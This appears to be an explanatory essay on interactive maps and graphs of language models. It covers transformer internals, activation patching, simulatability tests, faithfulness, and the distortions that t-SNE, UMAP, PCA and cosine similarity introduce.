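# Interactive maps and graphs of language models: what exploring them can teach a user

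## What would it mean to understand a language model by exploring a display of it?

A large language model is a program that continues text. It computes how likely each possible next piece of text is, using billions of numbers, called weights, that were fixed during training. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are applications built around such models. Nobody can read the weights like a manual, so researchers and hobbyists have built interactive displays, such as zoomable maps of words, networks of associations to follow, searchable catalogues of internal concepts, and diagrams of the steps behind a single answer.

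Whether exploring a map or graph of a language model leads to understanding depends on where the parts of the display come from and on what counts as understanding. Answering both questions requires some idea of how a model produces text.

### From a prompt to the next token

*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) uses the prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of" to explain a browser tool, also called PatchLens, for looking inside language models. Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the model used in the example, continues the prompt with "Rome". Like nearly all current language models, it is a transformer, a type of neural network that works in layers.

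The software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. "Colosseum" becomes four tokens in this model, the last of which is "um". The model then looks up each token in a table to get its embedding, a vector (a list of numbers) with thousands of entries. The token "city" gets the same embedding here as it would in a text about London traffic. Anything specific to this prompt has to come from the model's layers. The largest Llama 3.1 model has 126 layers.

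Each layer has two parts. *Attention* moves information between positions in the text. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the output of one attention unit, or head, at position i as

Σ aᵢⱼ xⱼ W, summed over all positions j ≤ i

where xⱼ is the current vector at position j, W is a matrix of learned weights, and aᵢⱼ is the share of attention that position i gives to position j. The model computes these shares afresh for every prompt. The condition j ≤ i is the causal mask: the vector at "um" can draw on the tokens before it but never on "city", which comes later. The second part of the layer, the *MLP* (multilayer perceptron), treats each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a simple non-linear function g, and multiplies by another matrix: g(x W₁) W₂.

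Attention heads and MLPs each add their output to the vector they work on instead of replacing it. This running sum, passed from layer to layer, is the residual stream, and its value at a given layer and position is an activation. The last vector is therefore the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the heads and MLPs. Ferrando and colleagues use this to split the model's final scores into one direct contribution per component. The split leaves out the indirect effects a component has by changing what later ones compute.

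After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the vector at "of" into a score zₜ for every token t in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p(t) = exp(zₜ/T) / Σₛ exp(zₛ/T)

T is the temperature, a setting that the user or the application chooses. *Transformer Explainer* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2024) shows its effect on GPT-2, a small older model. Raising the temperature from 0.5 to a much higher value lowers the probability of the token "visualize" from 73% to 22% and raises that of "create" from 16% to 21%. The program then draws one token according to the probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the whole model again for the next one. Each run also predicts the next token at every earlier position in the text, but a chat window never shows these predictions.

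Newer designs differ more in their components than in their overall structure. In *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, the machine-learning writer Raschka finds the open models of 2024 and 2025 structurally similar to GPT-2, though some models from 2026 mix two kinds of attention, such as Solar Open 2 (Raschka, *A Few Notable Open-Weight Models This Week*, 2026). Outsiders often cannot check the architecture of the best-known commercial systems. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that OpenAI has not disclosed the architecture of GPT-4 or GPT-5. Anyone outside such a company who wants to display a model's internals has to use a model with published weights.

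### Four kinds of display

To make an *embedding map*, someone chooses a set of words or texts and collects the model's vector for each. A dimensionality-reduction algorithm such as PCA or t-SNE then turns each vector into a point in two or three dimensions, with the aim of keeping similar vectors close together.

An *association graph* can be made without access to the model's internals. Its maker prompts the model many times, for instance asking which words "bread" brings to mind, and draws a link from "bread" to each answer.

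A *feature catalogue* is built from activations using a second network, usually a sparse autoencoder, that has learned to express each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Each feature is a direction in the activations that is meant to represent one concept. The catalogue has a page for each feature, with texts that activate it and a short label, typically written by another language model.

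An *attribution graph* covers one run of the model on one prompt. Its nodes are the features active in that run, and its links estimate how much each feature contributed to others and to the output. The features again come from a second network, often a transcoder, which imitates the model's MLP layers. The PatchLens grid also traces a run, but it doesn't need a second network. It applies the model's own unembedding matrix to the activation at every layer and position, a technique known as the logit lens, and shows the highest-scoring tokens.

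| Display | The model supplies | A second network or labeller supplies | A layout algorithm supplies | People choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding map | The vectors | Names for clusters, in some maps | The position of every point | The words or texts, and the algorithm's settings |
| Association graph | The answers | Merging of similar answers, in some graphs | The position of every node | The prompts, and what counts as a link |
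| Feature catalogue | The activations | The features and their labels | Positions, where the catalogue includes a map | The texts to search for examples, and the size of the dictionary |
| Attribution graph | The activations and output of one run | The features, their labels and the basis for the links | The arrangement of the nodes | The prompt, which weak links to drop, and which nodes to group |

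Viewers usually notice position first, but it doesn't come straight from the model in any of the four. Brath, Keim and colleagues (2023), in *The Role of Interactive Visualization in Explaining (Large) NLP Models*, give word clouds as a familiar example of this problem, since neither the place nor the colour of a word means anything in the usual layout. They also think graphs work well for showing relations among a few nodes but badly for showing global structure. Overall, they think interactive pictures help people form hypotheses about a model but rarely help confirm them.

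### Tests that a user could fail

If exploration produces hypotheses, a user who has understood something should be able to predict the model's behaviour correctly. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, call a model simulatable when a person can predict its behaviour on new inputs. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, formalise this idea. A person who has seen one input, the language model's output and an explanation forms a mental model, which gives either a predicted output or "cannot tell" for any other input. A good explanation should be general, so that the person can make predictions for many other inputs, and precise, so that those predictions match what the language model does. Someone who looks at a display of the Colosseum prompt and concludes only that this prompt gives Rome has learned nothing general. A more general conclusion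 would be that prompts of this form give the landmark's city, which predicts the output in thousands of cases, though some of those predictions may turn out wrong.

Hase and Bansal's basic test measures how much explanations help users predict a model's output. Users first study 16 examples together with the model's outputs, then predict its output on 16 or 32 new inputs. They then study the same 16 examples with explanations added and predict the outputs on the new inputs again. The change in accuracy measures the effect of the explanations. Users never see explanations of the test items, because many explanations reveal the model's output. They have to answer every item, so a method gains nothing from explaining only a few easy cases. The model is wrong on half of the items, so a user who solves the task instead of predicting the model gets only half of them right.

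Even with these precautions, a good score may have little to do with the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) studied tests in which language models stand in for human users. The stand-ins scored above 0.7 on several datasets when given only a description of the task and the names of the possible answers. Always giving the correct answer would have scored 0.5, so the stand-ins must have matched at least 40% of the errors made by the model being explained, without seeing any of its behavior. Apparently, they tend to make the same mistakes as that model. People may well do so too, which is why the comparison with unexplained examples matters.

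Users should be tested separately on whether they can predict a model's errors. Anyone who knows the capital of Australia will predict, with or without a display, that a model completes "The capital of Australia is" with "Canberra", but predicting where the model will fail requires knowledge of the model. Brath and colleagues reproduce a display in which a model's guesses for the blank in "Jane worked as a" are waitress, teacher and nurse, and its guesses for "Jim worked as a" are mechanic, carpenter and salesman. A user who has understood this display might expect the model to make mistakes on a text about a female mechanic, and could check. Poché and colleagues recommend that the model's errors make up a larger share of the test items than they would naturally, because they show what is peculiar to the model.

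A harder test is whether a user can predict the effects of interventions, which are deliberate changes to the model's activations. PatchLens lets a user run a second prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", and copy one activation from it into the Colosseum run. When Lincroft and colleagues replace the layer 20 activation at "um" with the one at "Tower" from the same layer, the output changes from "Rome" to "Paris". This follows from the steps described earlier. To work out what follows "of", later layers use attention to fetch information about the landmark from that position, and they now fetch information about the Eiffel Tower instead of the Colosseum. A user who has understood these steps should be able to predict this change before making it, and should also know when an intervention will have no effect. For example, copying the activation at the first word, "The", cannot change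 the output, because both prompts begin with that word and the causal mask prevents later words from affecting its activation, so the activation is identical in both runs.

The intervention also distinguishes what a model represents from what it uses. In the grid, the layer-20 activation at "Tower" has "France" as its top token and "Paris" in third place, which shows that the information is there. Only the copying shows that the output can depend on that information, and only for this position, layer and pair of prompts. Lincroft and colleagues state that one such experiment does not rule out the model also storing the information elsewhere.

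A user could remember "France first, Paris third" perfectly and still fail all these tests. Recall and satisfaction are both poor substitutes for testing whether a user can predict the model's behavior. Hase and Bansal found that users' ratings of explanations did not predict how much the explanations helped them. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) gave 28 people a model's own written explanations. Confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. Some evaluations of displays still collect ratings. For example, the user study in *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) was limited to subjective ratings and short-term use.

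Quizzes are better, but their content matters. The thirteen questions in the PatchLens study concern language models in general, such as whether they generate text one token at a time. Such facts are worth knowing, but a person could learn them from a textbook and still not know how Llama handles a particular prompt.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

These tests all examine the user, but the display can also be wrong about the model. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two properties that people easily confuse: plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to humans, and faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. The paper gives the example of a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful,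 the judge may rely on reasons that played no part in the prediction.

A user also cannot tell by looking at an explanation whether it is faithful, meaning that it matches the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who could judge this would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. A tidy graph with sensible labels is evidence only that the explanation is plausible.

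More surprisingly, they claim that a user's success at a task proves nothing about faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights words in the input as the supposed reasons for the model's output. It highlights random content words when the output is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users learn to distrust the explanations that highlight punctuation, and they make better decisions even though every explanation is false. By contrast, Hong and Roth, following Chen and colleagues, treat simulatability as a special case of faithfulness.

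The disagreement is partly about which test is meant. The punctuation trick works because users see an explanation for the very case they are judging. In Hase and Bansal's test they do not, and random highlights on old examples would teach them nothing about new ones. The objection still holds in a milder form, because a display could suggest a rule of thumb that predicts outputs well but has nothing to do with how the model computes them. Such a rule should fail once somebody changes an activation, since it isn't about activations, which is a good reason to use the intervention test as well. It is just as possible for a graph to be faithful but too intricate for anyone to predict anything from it.

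Jacovi and Goldberg do not expect any method to be perfectly faithful, because an explanation simplifies the model and so will differ from it on some inputs. They want faithfulness judged by degree, with evidence about which models, tasks or inputs a method is faithful enough for.

### Who is looking

Users differ in how faithful a display they need and in which test matters most to them. Brath and colleagues describe the general user, such as someone who occasionally uses a translation program, as knowing little about either the model or the subject matter. This user may want to know whether the model is biased, and would probably find the ability to foresee its errors most useful. Domain experts, such as physicians working with medical texts, know the subject matter and often treat the model as a black box. They need to see how the model encodes the concepts of their field. Model builders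 look for bugs, want fine detail about structure and weights, and are the most likely to care about interventions.

The displays that go deepest into a model's internals mostly serve this last group. In *On Behalf of the Stakeholders*, Calderon and Reichart (2024) analysed a decade of research across several fields and found that explanations of internal components are rarely used outside language-processing research. Cho and colleagues say that tools for tracing a model's circuits often require a deep background in machine learning. Even a plain grid can be an obstacle. When thirteen philosophy students tried an early notebook version of the logit lens with Lincroft and colleagues, ten said they were slightly or not at all familiar with heat maps.

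The model in the display is usually not the assistant that general users talk to. A commercial assistant may also receive hidden instructions from the company and documents fetched by a search, so a correct prediction about the model alone can be wrong about the product. Lincroft and colleagues raise this problem, and their study did not test whether anything people learned in PatchLens carried over to a chat assistant.

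## How much of an embedding map comes from the model, and how much from the drawing method?

An embedding map starts as a table with one row of numbers for each word or text. A row typically has 300 numbers in word2vec and GloVe, two older methods that give every word a single fixed vector. It has 768 in the base version of BERT, a Google language model that computes a different vector for a word in each sentence. The model supplies all of these numbers, but a point on a flat map has only two coordinates, and what they preserve of the row depends on the dimensionality-reduction algorithm that computes them.

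### How the algorithms place the dots

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the vectors vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to it. Each vector's positions along these two directions become its coordinates on the screen. If λ₁, λ₂, … λ_D are the variances along all D such directions, from largest to smallest, the picture keeps this share of the total:

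(λ₁ + λ₂) / (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_D)

PCA works like casting a shadow on a wall, so it can shorten distances but never lengthen them. Dots far apart on a PCA map therefore stand for vectors at least that far apart, but dots that touch may stand for vectors that differ a lot in directions the map leaves out. A map that keeps 80% of the variance is more reliable than one that keeps 5%, so the percentage should appear next to the map.

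The direction of greatest variation may also have little to do with the viewer's question. *Visual Exploration of Semantic Relationships in Neural Word Embeddings* (Liu, Bremer and colleagues, 2018) applied PCA to nouns and their plurals. The resulting map separated words by meaning, such as animals from fruits, and hid the difference between singular and plural.

The second common method, t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding, from 2008), tries to keep neighbours together. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, set out its steps. For each vector i, the algorithm first gives every other vector j a probability of being its neighbour:

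p(j|i) = exp(−dᵢⱼ² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−dᵢₖ² / 2σᵢ²)

Here dᵢⱼ is the distance between the two vectors, and σᵢ sets how fast the probability falls with distance. Suppose the table has only three other words, at distances 1, 2 and 3 from "bread", and σᵢ is 1. Their probabilities are then 81%, 18% and 1%.

The user chooses a *perplexity* ρ, and the algorithm adjusts σᵢ for each vector until the entropy of its probabilities equals log₂ ρ. ρ equally likely neighbours would have this entropy, so perplexity acts as an effective number of neighbours. For "bread" it is about 1.7. Vectors in crowded regions get a smaller σ than vectors in sparse regions, so that all have the same effective number of neighbours, and this removes much of the information about density.

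The algorithm then averages the two directions, so that Pᵢⱼ = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / 2n for n vectors, and compares the result with similarities between the dots on the screen:

Qᵢⱼ = (1 + eᵢⱼ²)⁻¹ / Σ (1 + eₖₗ²)⁻¹, summed over all pairs of dots k ≠ l

where eᵢⱼ is the distance between dots i and j. This formula comes from the Student t-distribution, which falls off much more slowly than the bell curve in the first formula. Leaving normalisation aside, a word at distance 1 from "bread" scores 0.61 and a word at distance 3 scores 0.011. To match those scores, the dots would have to lie 0.8 and 9.4 units away. A threefold difference in distance has become almost twelvefold, which is one source of the wide gaps that make t-SNE maps look so orderly.

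Finally, the algorithm moves the dots by small steps to reduce the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two sets of similarities:

KL = Σ Pᵢⱼ log(Pᵢⱼ / Qᵢⱼ)

Each term is weighted by Pᵢⱼ, so the penalty is large for drawing true neighbours far apart and small for drawing non-neighbours close together. The process stops at a local minimum, where no small move reduces the total penalty, so a different starting arrangement can lead to a different map.

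UMAP, introduced in 2018, first links each vector to a fixed number of nearest neighbours in a weighted graph. It then arranges the dots so that a similar graph built from them matches the first one, with the mismatch measured by cross-entropy. *On UMAP's true loss function* (2021) analyses this optimisation and warns users never to trust what they see in a UMAP map without an experiment to confirm it.

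### Four points that don't fit on a page

Four words whose vectors all lie at distance 1 from one another form a regular tetrahedron, a pyramid with four identical triangular faces. On a screen, three of them can form an equilateral triangle, but there is no point at distance 1 from all three where the fourth could go. If someone draws the words as a square with sides of 1, four of the six distances are right, but the two diagonals are √2, about 1.41. A viewer would conclude that each word has two close relatives and one more distant one. The vectors contain no such pattern, and the choice of which pairs go on the diagonals is arbitrary.

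No arrangement of four separate dots on a plane can bring the ratio of the longest distance to the shortest below √2. Three of the dots always form an angle of at least 90 degrees, and the side opposite that angle is at least √2 times as long as the shorter of the other two. PCA keeps two thirds of the variance of four equally distant points, which form a regular tetrahedron, whichever way it turns them. t-SNE can get a perfect score only by putting all four dots on the same spot, because the distances are then all zero and therefore equal.

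The problem grows with the number of points. A space with k dimensions can hold at most k + 1 points that are all the same distance apart, so 200 such points need 199 dimensions. A two-dimensional PCA map of them keeps 2/199 of the variance, or about 1%. If dots must stay at least 1 unit apart, each takes up a small disc of area, so the area of the map grows with the number of dots, n, and its width grows with √n. In a map of 10,000 equidistant vectors, some pair of dots must be at least 99 times as far apart as some other pair.

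Vectors from a real model are never exactly equidistant, but Bergam and colleagues note that many high-dimensional datasets come close. *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualizations* (2025), by the same three researchers, extends the problem from distances to neighbours. For almost all inputs, any method that draws in a fixed small number of dimensions must misrepresent which points are neighbours.

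### What a cluster on the map proves

*Clustering with t-SNE, provably* (Linderman and Steinerberger, 2017) proves that t-SNE will find well-separated clusters if the data contain them. The viewer has the opposite problem of working out whether clusters on the map are also in the data.

Bergam and colleagues show that you can't tell from a t-SNE map how strong the clusters are, because adding the same amount to every squared distance doesn't change the map. In the "bread" example, adding 100 to the squared distances moves the three words from distances 1, 2 and 3 to 10.05, 10.20 and 10.44. The farthest word is then only 4% farther away than the nearest, instead of three times as far. The probabilities remain 81%, 18% and 1%, because the extra factor exp(−100/2σ²) appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels out.

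The silhouette score measures how well separated clusters are, on a scale from −1 to 1, by comparing a point's average distance to its own cluster with its average distance to the nearest other cluster. For any dataset with clusters, there is provably another dataset with exactly the same possible t-SNE maps and a silhouette score as close to zero as one likes. One such dataset, built from a real set of 2,638 cells, produces a map that is hard to tell from the original's. Each point's neighbours are in the same order of distance in both datasets, so the map reflects which points are nearest but not how much nearer they are.

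Small changes in the data can also produce large changes on the map. The team started with 200 equidistant points, altered the distances by no more than about 1%, and got strikingly different maps. In another test, they took 400 points from two groups in 2,000 dimensions, which t-SNE separated cleanly. When they added one point at the overall average, the two clusters disappeared. In so many dimensions, the average is closer to most points than they are to each other, so the added point became the nearest neighbour of nearly every other point.

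Added points can also distort maps of text. Bergam and colleagues used RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, to turn 2,225 BBC news articles into vectors. Adding 220 specially placed points halved the silhouette score of the articles on the map, measured against their real topics, even though the articles' vectors had not changed. An ordinary user is unlikely to add points designed to do damage, but the choice of words or texts still affects where each one appears.

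t-SNE can also hide outliers by drawing them close to the other points. Bergam and colleagues measure how far an outlier stands out by dividing its distance from the other points by the width of that group. They prove that for large datasets this ratio cannot go much above 3.27 on a finished t-SNE map, however extreme the outlier is in the data. In practice it seldom exceeded 0.2. On a sample of financial data with 50 fraudulent users among 5,050, t-SNE mixed the fraudulent users in with the others, while PCA mostly kept them apart.

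*Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* (Jeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless lists outlier spotting among the tasks that suit both methods. It cites an experiment in which people spotted outliers better with t-SNE and UMAP than with PCA. Both findings can be true, because a map can show an odd point apart from a cluster without showing how odd it is. But the fraud example shows that a t-SNE map without outliers is poor evidence that the data have none.

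Bergam and colleagues found similar faults in UMAP in preliminary tests. It was just as unstable for nearly equidistant points, though adding a single point did less harm.

Jeon and colleagues consider both methods suitable for finding neighbours and clusters, but unsuitable for judging the distance between two points or clusters, the density of a cluster, or the separation between labelled classes. PCA suits those tasks better, though only as far as its two directions capture the variation. A large island on a t-SNE map of words may therefore be a tight group that the algorithm has spread out, and a wide gap between nouns and verbs is weak evidence of how differently the model represents them.

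These warnings have had limited effect. Jeon and colleagues reviewed 136 papers on visual-analysis systems and found t-SNE in 75 of them and UMAP in 31, often used for tasks they don't suit. More than 40% of the papers gave no reason for their choice of method. Of the 12 practitioners they interviewed, five had trouble choosing a final map because the settings changed it so much, and three used UMAP partly because reviewers might criticize an alternative. However, *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found PCA far more common than either method across biology, chemistry, physics and business.

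### The elephant dispute

Biologists use the same algorithms to map cells, with a vector of gene activity in place of a word vector, and have debated these methods in more detail than language researchers have. Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours in the data with its 30 nearest on t-SNE and UMAP maps. The average mismatch (Jaccard distance) was above 0.7, which corresponds to fewer than 14 shared neighbours out of 30. On the maps, groups whose cells were all close together in the data looked as scattered as groups whose cells were all far apart.

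In one test, Chari and Pachter trained a neural network to arrange cells in the shape of an elephant. The elephant did about as well as t-SNE and UMAP on two measures, one for distances between cell types and one for the spread within each type. They concluded that such maps are arbitrary and counterproductive for exploring data.

Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced these scores but objected that both measure distances, which t-SNE and UMAP were never meant to preserve. They instead checked whether a cell's ten nearest neighbours on the map belonged to the same type. The figure was above 90% for t-SNE and UMAP and below 62% for PCA and the elephant. The cell types had come from clustering, which might have favoured t-SNE and UMAP, so they repeated the analysis on simulated data with known classes and reached the same conclusion.

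The maps preserved exact neighbours much less well. For every method, fewer than 40% of a cell's ten nearest neighbours in the data were also among its ten nearest on the map. The evidence supports Lause and colleagues on groups, and Chari and Pachter on anything finer. If word maps behave the same way, the dot for "bread" will probably lie among other foods, but the nearest dot may well not be its closest word in the embedding.

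Lause and colleagues also found much higher silhouette scores on the t-SNE and UMAP maps than in the original data. Bergam and colleagues warn about this exaggeration, but Lause and colleagues see it as an advantage because they think distances in many dimensions blur real groups. That defence is fair when biologists can confirm a cell type by other means, but with a language model there is often no independent list of groups to check the map against.

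Neither side recommends measuring anything on the map, and Lause and colleagues want users to check every hypothesis against the full data.

### Checking the picture against the vectors

Interactive tools can make this checking easier. Google's Embedding Projector, released in 2016, let users rotate and zoom a two- or three-dimensional map, inspect single points and look up their neighbours in the full space. Liu and colleagues built a tool that colours each dot on a t-SNE map by how well the map preserves its neighbourhood. Selecting a word draws lines to its true nearest neighbours, with thicker lines for closer ones. One expert told them that people who find a word in an odd place tend to suspect the vectors before the map, though in Liu and colleagues' experience the map is more often the cause.

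They also looked at a well-known kind of picture, in which lines from "man" to "woman" and from "king" to "queen" run parallel. To make such pictures clearer, their tool searches for a two-dimensional view that puts one half of each pair on the left and the other half on the right. A typical picture shows about 30 pairs, or 60 words, whose embeddings have 300 dimensions. With that many dimensions, almost any division of 60 words into two groups, even a random one, has a view that separates them perfectly, so a neat picture proves very little by itself.

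A significance test addresses this problem. The tool picks random word pairs, finds the best view for them in the same way, and adds up the angles between their lines. Repeating this many times shows how much misalignment to expect when no relationship exists. The user can then see whether the total for the real pairs is clearly below that range. Countries and their capitals passed the test by a wider margin than adjectives and their opposites.

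Liu and colleagues admit that random pairs are a weak comparison, and suggest a stricter one that draws the pairs from two random categories of words. They also check directly by measuring the angles between lines in all 300 dimensions. The lines linking countries to nationalities looked among the most parallel in the PCA pictures of the 14 relationships they studied, yet most pairs of these lines had a cosine distance of 0.3 to 0.5. If that means one minus the cosine, as it usually does, the angles were between 45 and 60 degrees. The number of such cases surprised one of their experts. Even when a relationship passes this check, which covers only the vectors, the model may not use it.

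### Names on the map and comparisons between maps

Large maps need labels, and the procedure that chooses them also shapes what the user sees. *WIZMAP* (Wang, Hohman and Chau, 2023) presents a browser tool for maps with millions of points. The tool first projects the vectors, usually with UMAP, then divides the flat map into four squares, each of those into four smaller ones, and so on. It labels each square with words that are common in the texts whose dots fall inside it and rare elsewhere. Zooming in brings up labels for smaller squares. Labelling 1.8 million texts at three levels takes about 55 seconds on a laptop.

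The labels accurately describe the texts in a square, but UMAP determines which texts are in it. If it places two unrelated groups side by side, one label may cover both and make them look like one topic. The paper's own examples show how easily a user can read too much into such a map. One imaginary user adjusts UMAP until the points look well spread out. Another sees art prompts far from photography prompts and infers from the distance that their meanings differ, which Jeon and colleagues advise against. Wang and colleagues leave a study of real users to future work.

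Other tools compare two sets of vectors, such as those from two versions of a model. *Emblaze* (2022) traces how points move from one map to the other. The Embedding Comparator, from the same year, points users to the words whose neighbourhoods change most, so they don't have to search for differences by eye. Its designers interviewed 13 data analysts, model developers and computational linguists. According to the summary of these interviews in *Explainable Mapper* (Yan, Sevastjanova and colleagues, 2026), some compared embeddings to learn how a model behaves, and others inspected them to learn about their data. Both groups used the maps to form hypotheses and then check them.

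### A graph of overlapping clusters

Explainable Mapper, Yan and colleagues' tool, draws a graph in which each node is a cluster of word vectors. It finds the clusters before any flattening. It computes one number for each vector, by default its length, which reflects how strongly the model responds to the word. It then divides the range of these numbers into overlapping intervals. A comparison of BERT with its successor ModernBERT used 50 intervals with 30% overlap. Within each interval, the DBSCAN algorithm groups vectors that are close together in all 768 dimensions. Each group becomes a node, and two nodes are linked if they share at least one vector.

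A link therefore has a definite meaning, unlike closeness on a t-SNE map. It still depends on choices that don't come from the model: the number computed for each vector, the intervals and their overlap, and how close two vectors must be to count as neighbours. In the default layout, a node's position means little. A second layout places nodes according to a projection such as PCA, which brings back some of the distortion.

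Yan and colleagues drew the same vectors for "my", "your", "our", "her", "his" and "their", taken from layer 4 of a BERT model, with PCA, with UMAP and as a graph. PCA mixes the first three words in one region and the last three in another. UMAP splits the six into five mostly separate islands. The graph shows a single connected structure that gradually branches into nodes for individual words. A user might therefore believe that the model strictly separates these words after seeing only the UMAP map, but believe the opposite after seeing only the graph.

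In another example, they follow the word "since" through the layers. Uses about time ("since Monday") and uses about causes ("since it rained") are mixed in layer 1, lie along one path in layer 6 and form separate parts of the graph in layer 12. This is a real change in the vectors, but the team had trained this copy of BERT to sort prepositions into 41 categories of meaning, so some of the separation in the last layer may come from that training.

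To explain a node, the tool gives its words and their sentences to another language model, GPT-4o in the BERT study, which writes a short description and three keywords. The tool then checks the description:

1. A language model rewrites each sentence, five times by default, changing a word or so but keeping the word under study.
2. BERT computes new vectors, and the tool keeps only the sentences whose vectors still belong to the node.
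3. The language model describes the node again, this time from the rewritten sentences.
4. A small third model, MiniLM, turns both descriptions into vectors, and their cosine similarity becomes a consistency score.

Yan and colleagues stress that a high score shows stability, not correctness. A vague description such as "words used in various contexts" would still fit after almost any rewriting, and a labeller with a fixed bias would make the same mistake twice. Step 2 also discards the sentences in which the word leaves the node. These are useful evidence, because a correct description should help to predict which changes push the word out. A user could test this by hand, since the tool also shows where a word lands as its sentence changes step by step.

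Six researchers tried the tool in 90-minute sessions. All had worked with projections of embeddings, but none had used this kind of graph. They chose part of the graph to study 26 times. The graph's shape or symbols guided 13 of those choices, the ordinary projection six, a word search five and the automatic labels two. One participant found a node containing "continue", "remain" and "account" hard to interpret, asked for an explanation, and concluded that the node represented continuity. Another said they would skip any explanation with a very low score. The study did not measure whether the participants' conclusions about BERT were correct.

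The tool's results so far also cover only models like BERT, which read a whole sentence at once. Models such as Llama and GPT use a causal mask, so rewriting the end of a sentence would not change the vectors of earlier words. Yan and colleagues say the tool will need different ways of altering sentences before it can handle these models.

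## Do distances and directions between vectors show how the model computes?

Looking up a word's neighbours in the full space, as the better map tools allow, avoids the distortions of the drawing. The user still needs a measure of closeness, and the most common one is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + u_D v_D) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The sum on top is the dot product, and ‖u‖ is the length of u. The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Doubling every number in a vector doesn't change the result, because the formula divides by length. But the length of a token's vector affects the dot products that the model uses to compute its final scores.

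### Why a cosine of 0.95 can mean very little

If a model's vectors pointed evenly in all directions, the cosine between two randomly chosen words would average 0. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) measured this average in each layer of GPT-2, BERT and an older model, ELMo. In GPT-2 it was about 0.6 from layer 2 to layer 8, then rose to almost 1 in the last layer. The vectors occupy a narrow cone, a property known as anisotropy.

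Suppose two uses of "dog" have a cosine of 0.95. If random pairs of words average 0, the model represents the two uses almost identically, but if random pairs average 0.99, the two uses are less alike than an average random pair. Ethayarajh therefore subtracts the random average for the same layer from every score, and anyone with access to the vectors can do the same. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) offers a simple check of whether cosine is reliable for a given text encoder.

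In *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) found that BERT's cosines understate the similarity of frequent words relative to human judgements, even after allowing for words with several meanings. Subtracting one number per layer doesn't correct this, so a common word may seem to have fewer close relatives than a rare one just because it is common.

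A more basic objection is that the cosine between two vectors can change while the model's predictions stay the same. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) studies this in recommender systems, using linear models that predict a person's interest in an item from the dot product of two learned vectors. If two films are at (1, 1) and (1, −1) and a viewer is at (3, 2), the dot products are 5 and 1, and the films' cosine is 0. Dividing the second number of each film by 10 and multiplying the viewer's by 10 leaves the dot products, and therefore the predictions, unchanged, but raises the films' cosine to 0.98.

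Steck and colleagues prove that one common training objective does not determine this scaling. In one extreme case, an equally good solution gives every pair of different items a cosine of exactly 0. A second objective, which penalises large numbers in the two sets of vectors separately, does determine the scaling, but nobody knows whether the resulting scaling is the one that best captures meaning. The proof covers only linear models. Steck and colleagues conjecture that deep networks have similar or worse problems.

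### King, man, woman, queen

The best-known claim about directions is that "king" − "man" + "woman" gives "queen". The arithmetic subtracts and adds word vectors from a method such as word2vec, number by number, and the answer is the word whose vector is nearest to the result. The usual procedure excludes "king", "man" and "woman" from the candidates. Without this step, the nearest word is often "king" itself.

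Some geometry explains why. If d is the step from "man" to "woman", then king + d lies at distance ‖d‖ from "king". If the step from "king" to "queen" has the same length as d but is at an angle θ to it, then king + d lies at distance 2‖d‖ sin(θ/2) from "queen". "Queen" is nearer than "king" only if θ is below 60 degrees. Many of the country-to-nationality lines that Liu and colleagues measured seem to have been 45 to 60 degrees apart, so analogies built on them would only narrowly meet this condition.

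When "king" is excluded from the possible answers, "queen" may rank first only because it is the nearest other word to "king". A user can check by leaving out "− man + woman" and seeing whether the top answer changes. If it does, the step carries some information about gender.

Even when an analogy between word vectors works, it gives information about text. Word2vec and GloVe learn only from which words occur near which others, and Ethayarajh notes that both are, in theory, equivalent to compressing a table of these counts. The words found near "king" differ from those near "queen" in some of the same ways that the words near "man" differ from those near "woman". A successful analogy is not evidence that a language model subtracts one vector from another when someone asks it for the female counterpart of a king.

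### One token, many activations

A language model's embedding table also has one vector per token, but the model's layers then change that vector to fit the text. In a Llama 3 model, each vector has 4,096 numbers, according to Quanta Magazine's *How 'Embeddings' Encode What Words Mean*.

For words that appeared in at least five different contexts, Ethayarajh measured how much of the variation in each word's vectors a single fixed vector could account for. After he corrected for anisotropy, the average was below 5% in every layer of all three models. "The", "of" and "to" had some of the most variable vectors, so a few dictionary senses per word can't explain all the variation. In GPT-2, the vectors of two words from the same sentence were no more alike than those of two random words.

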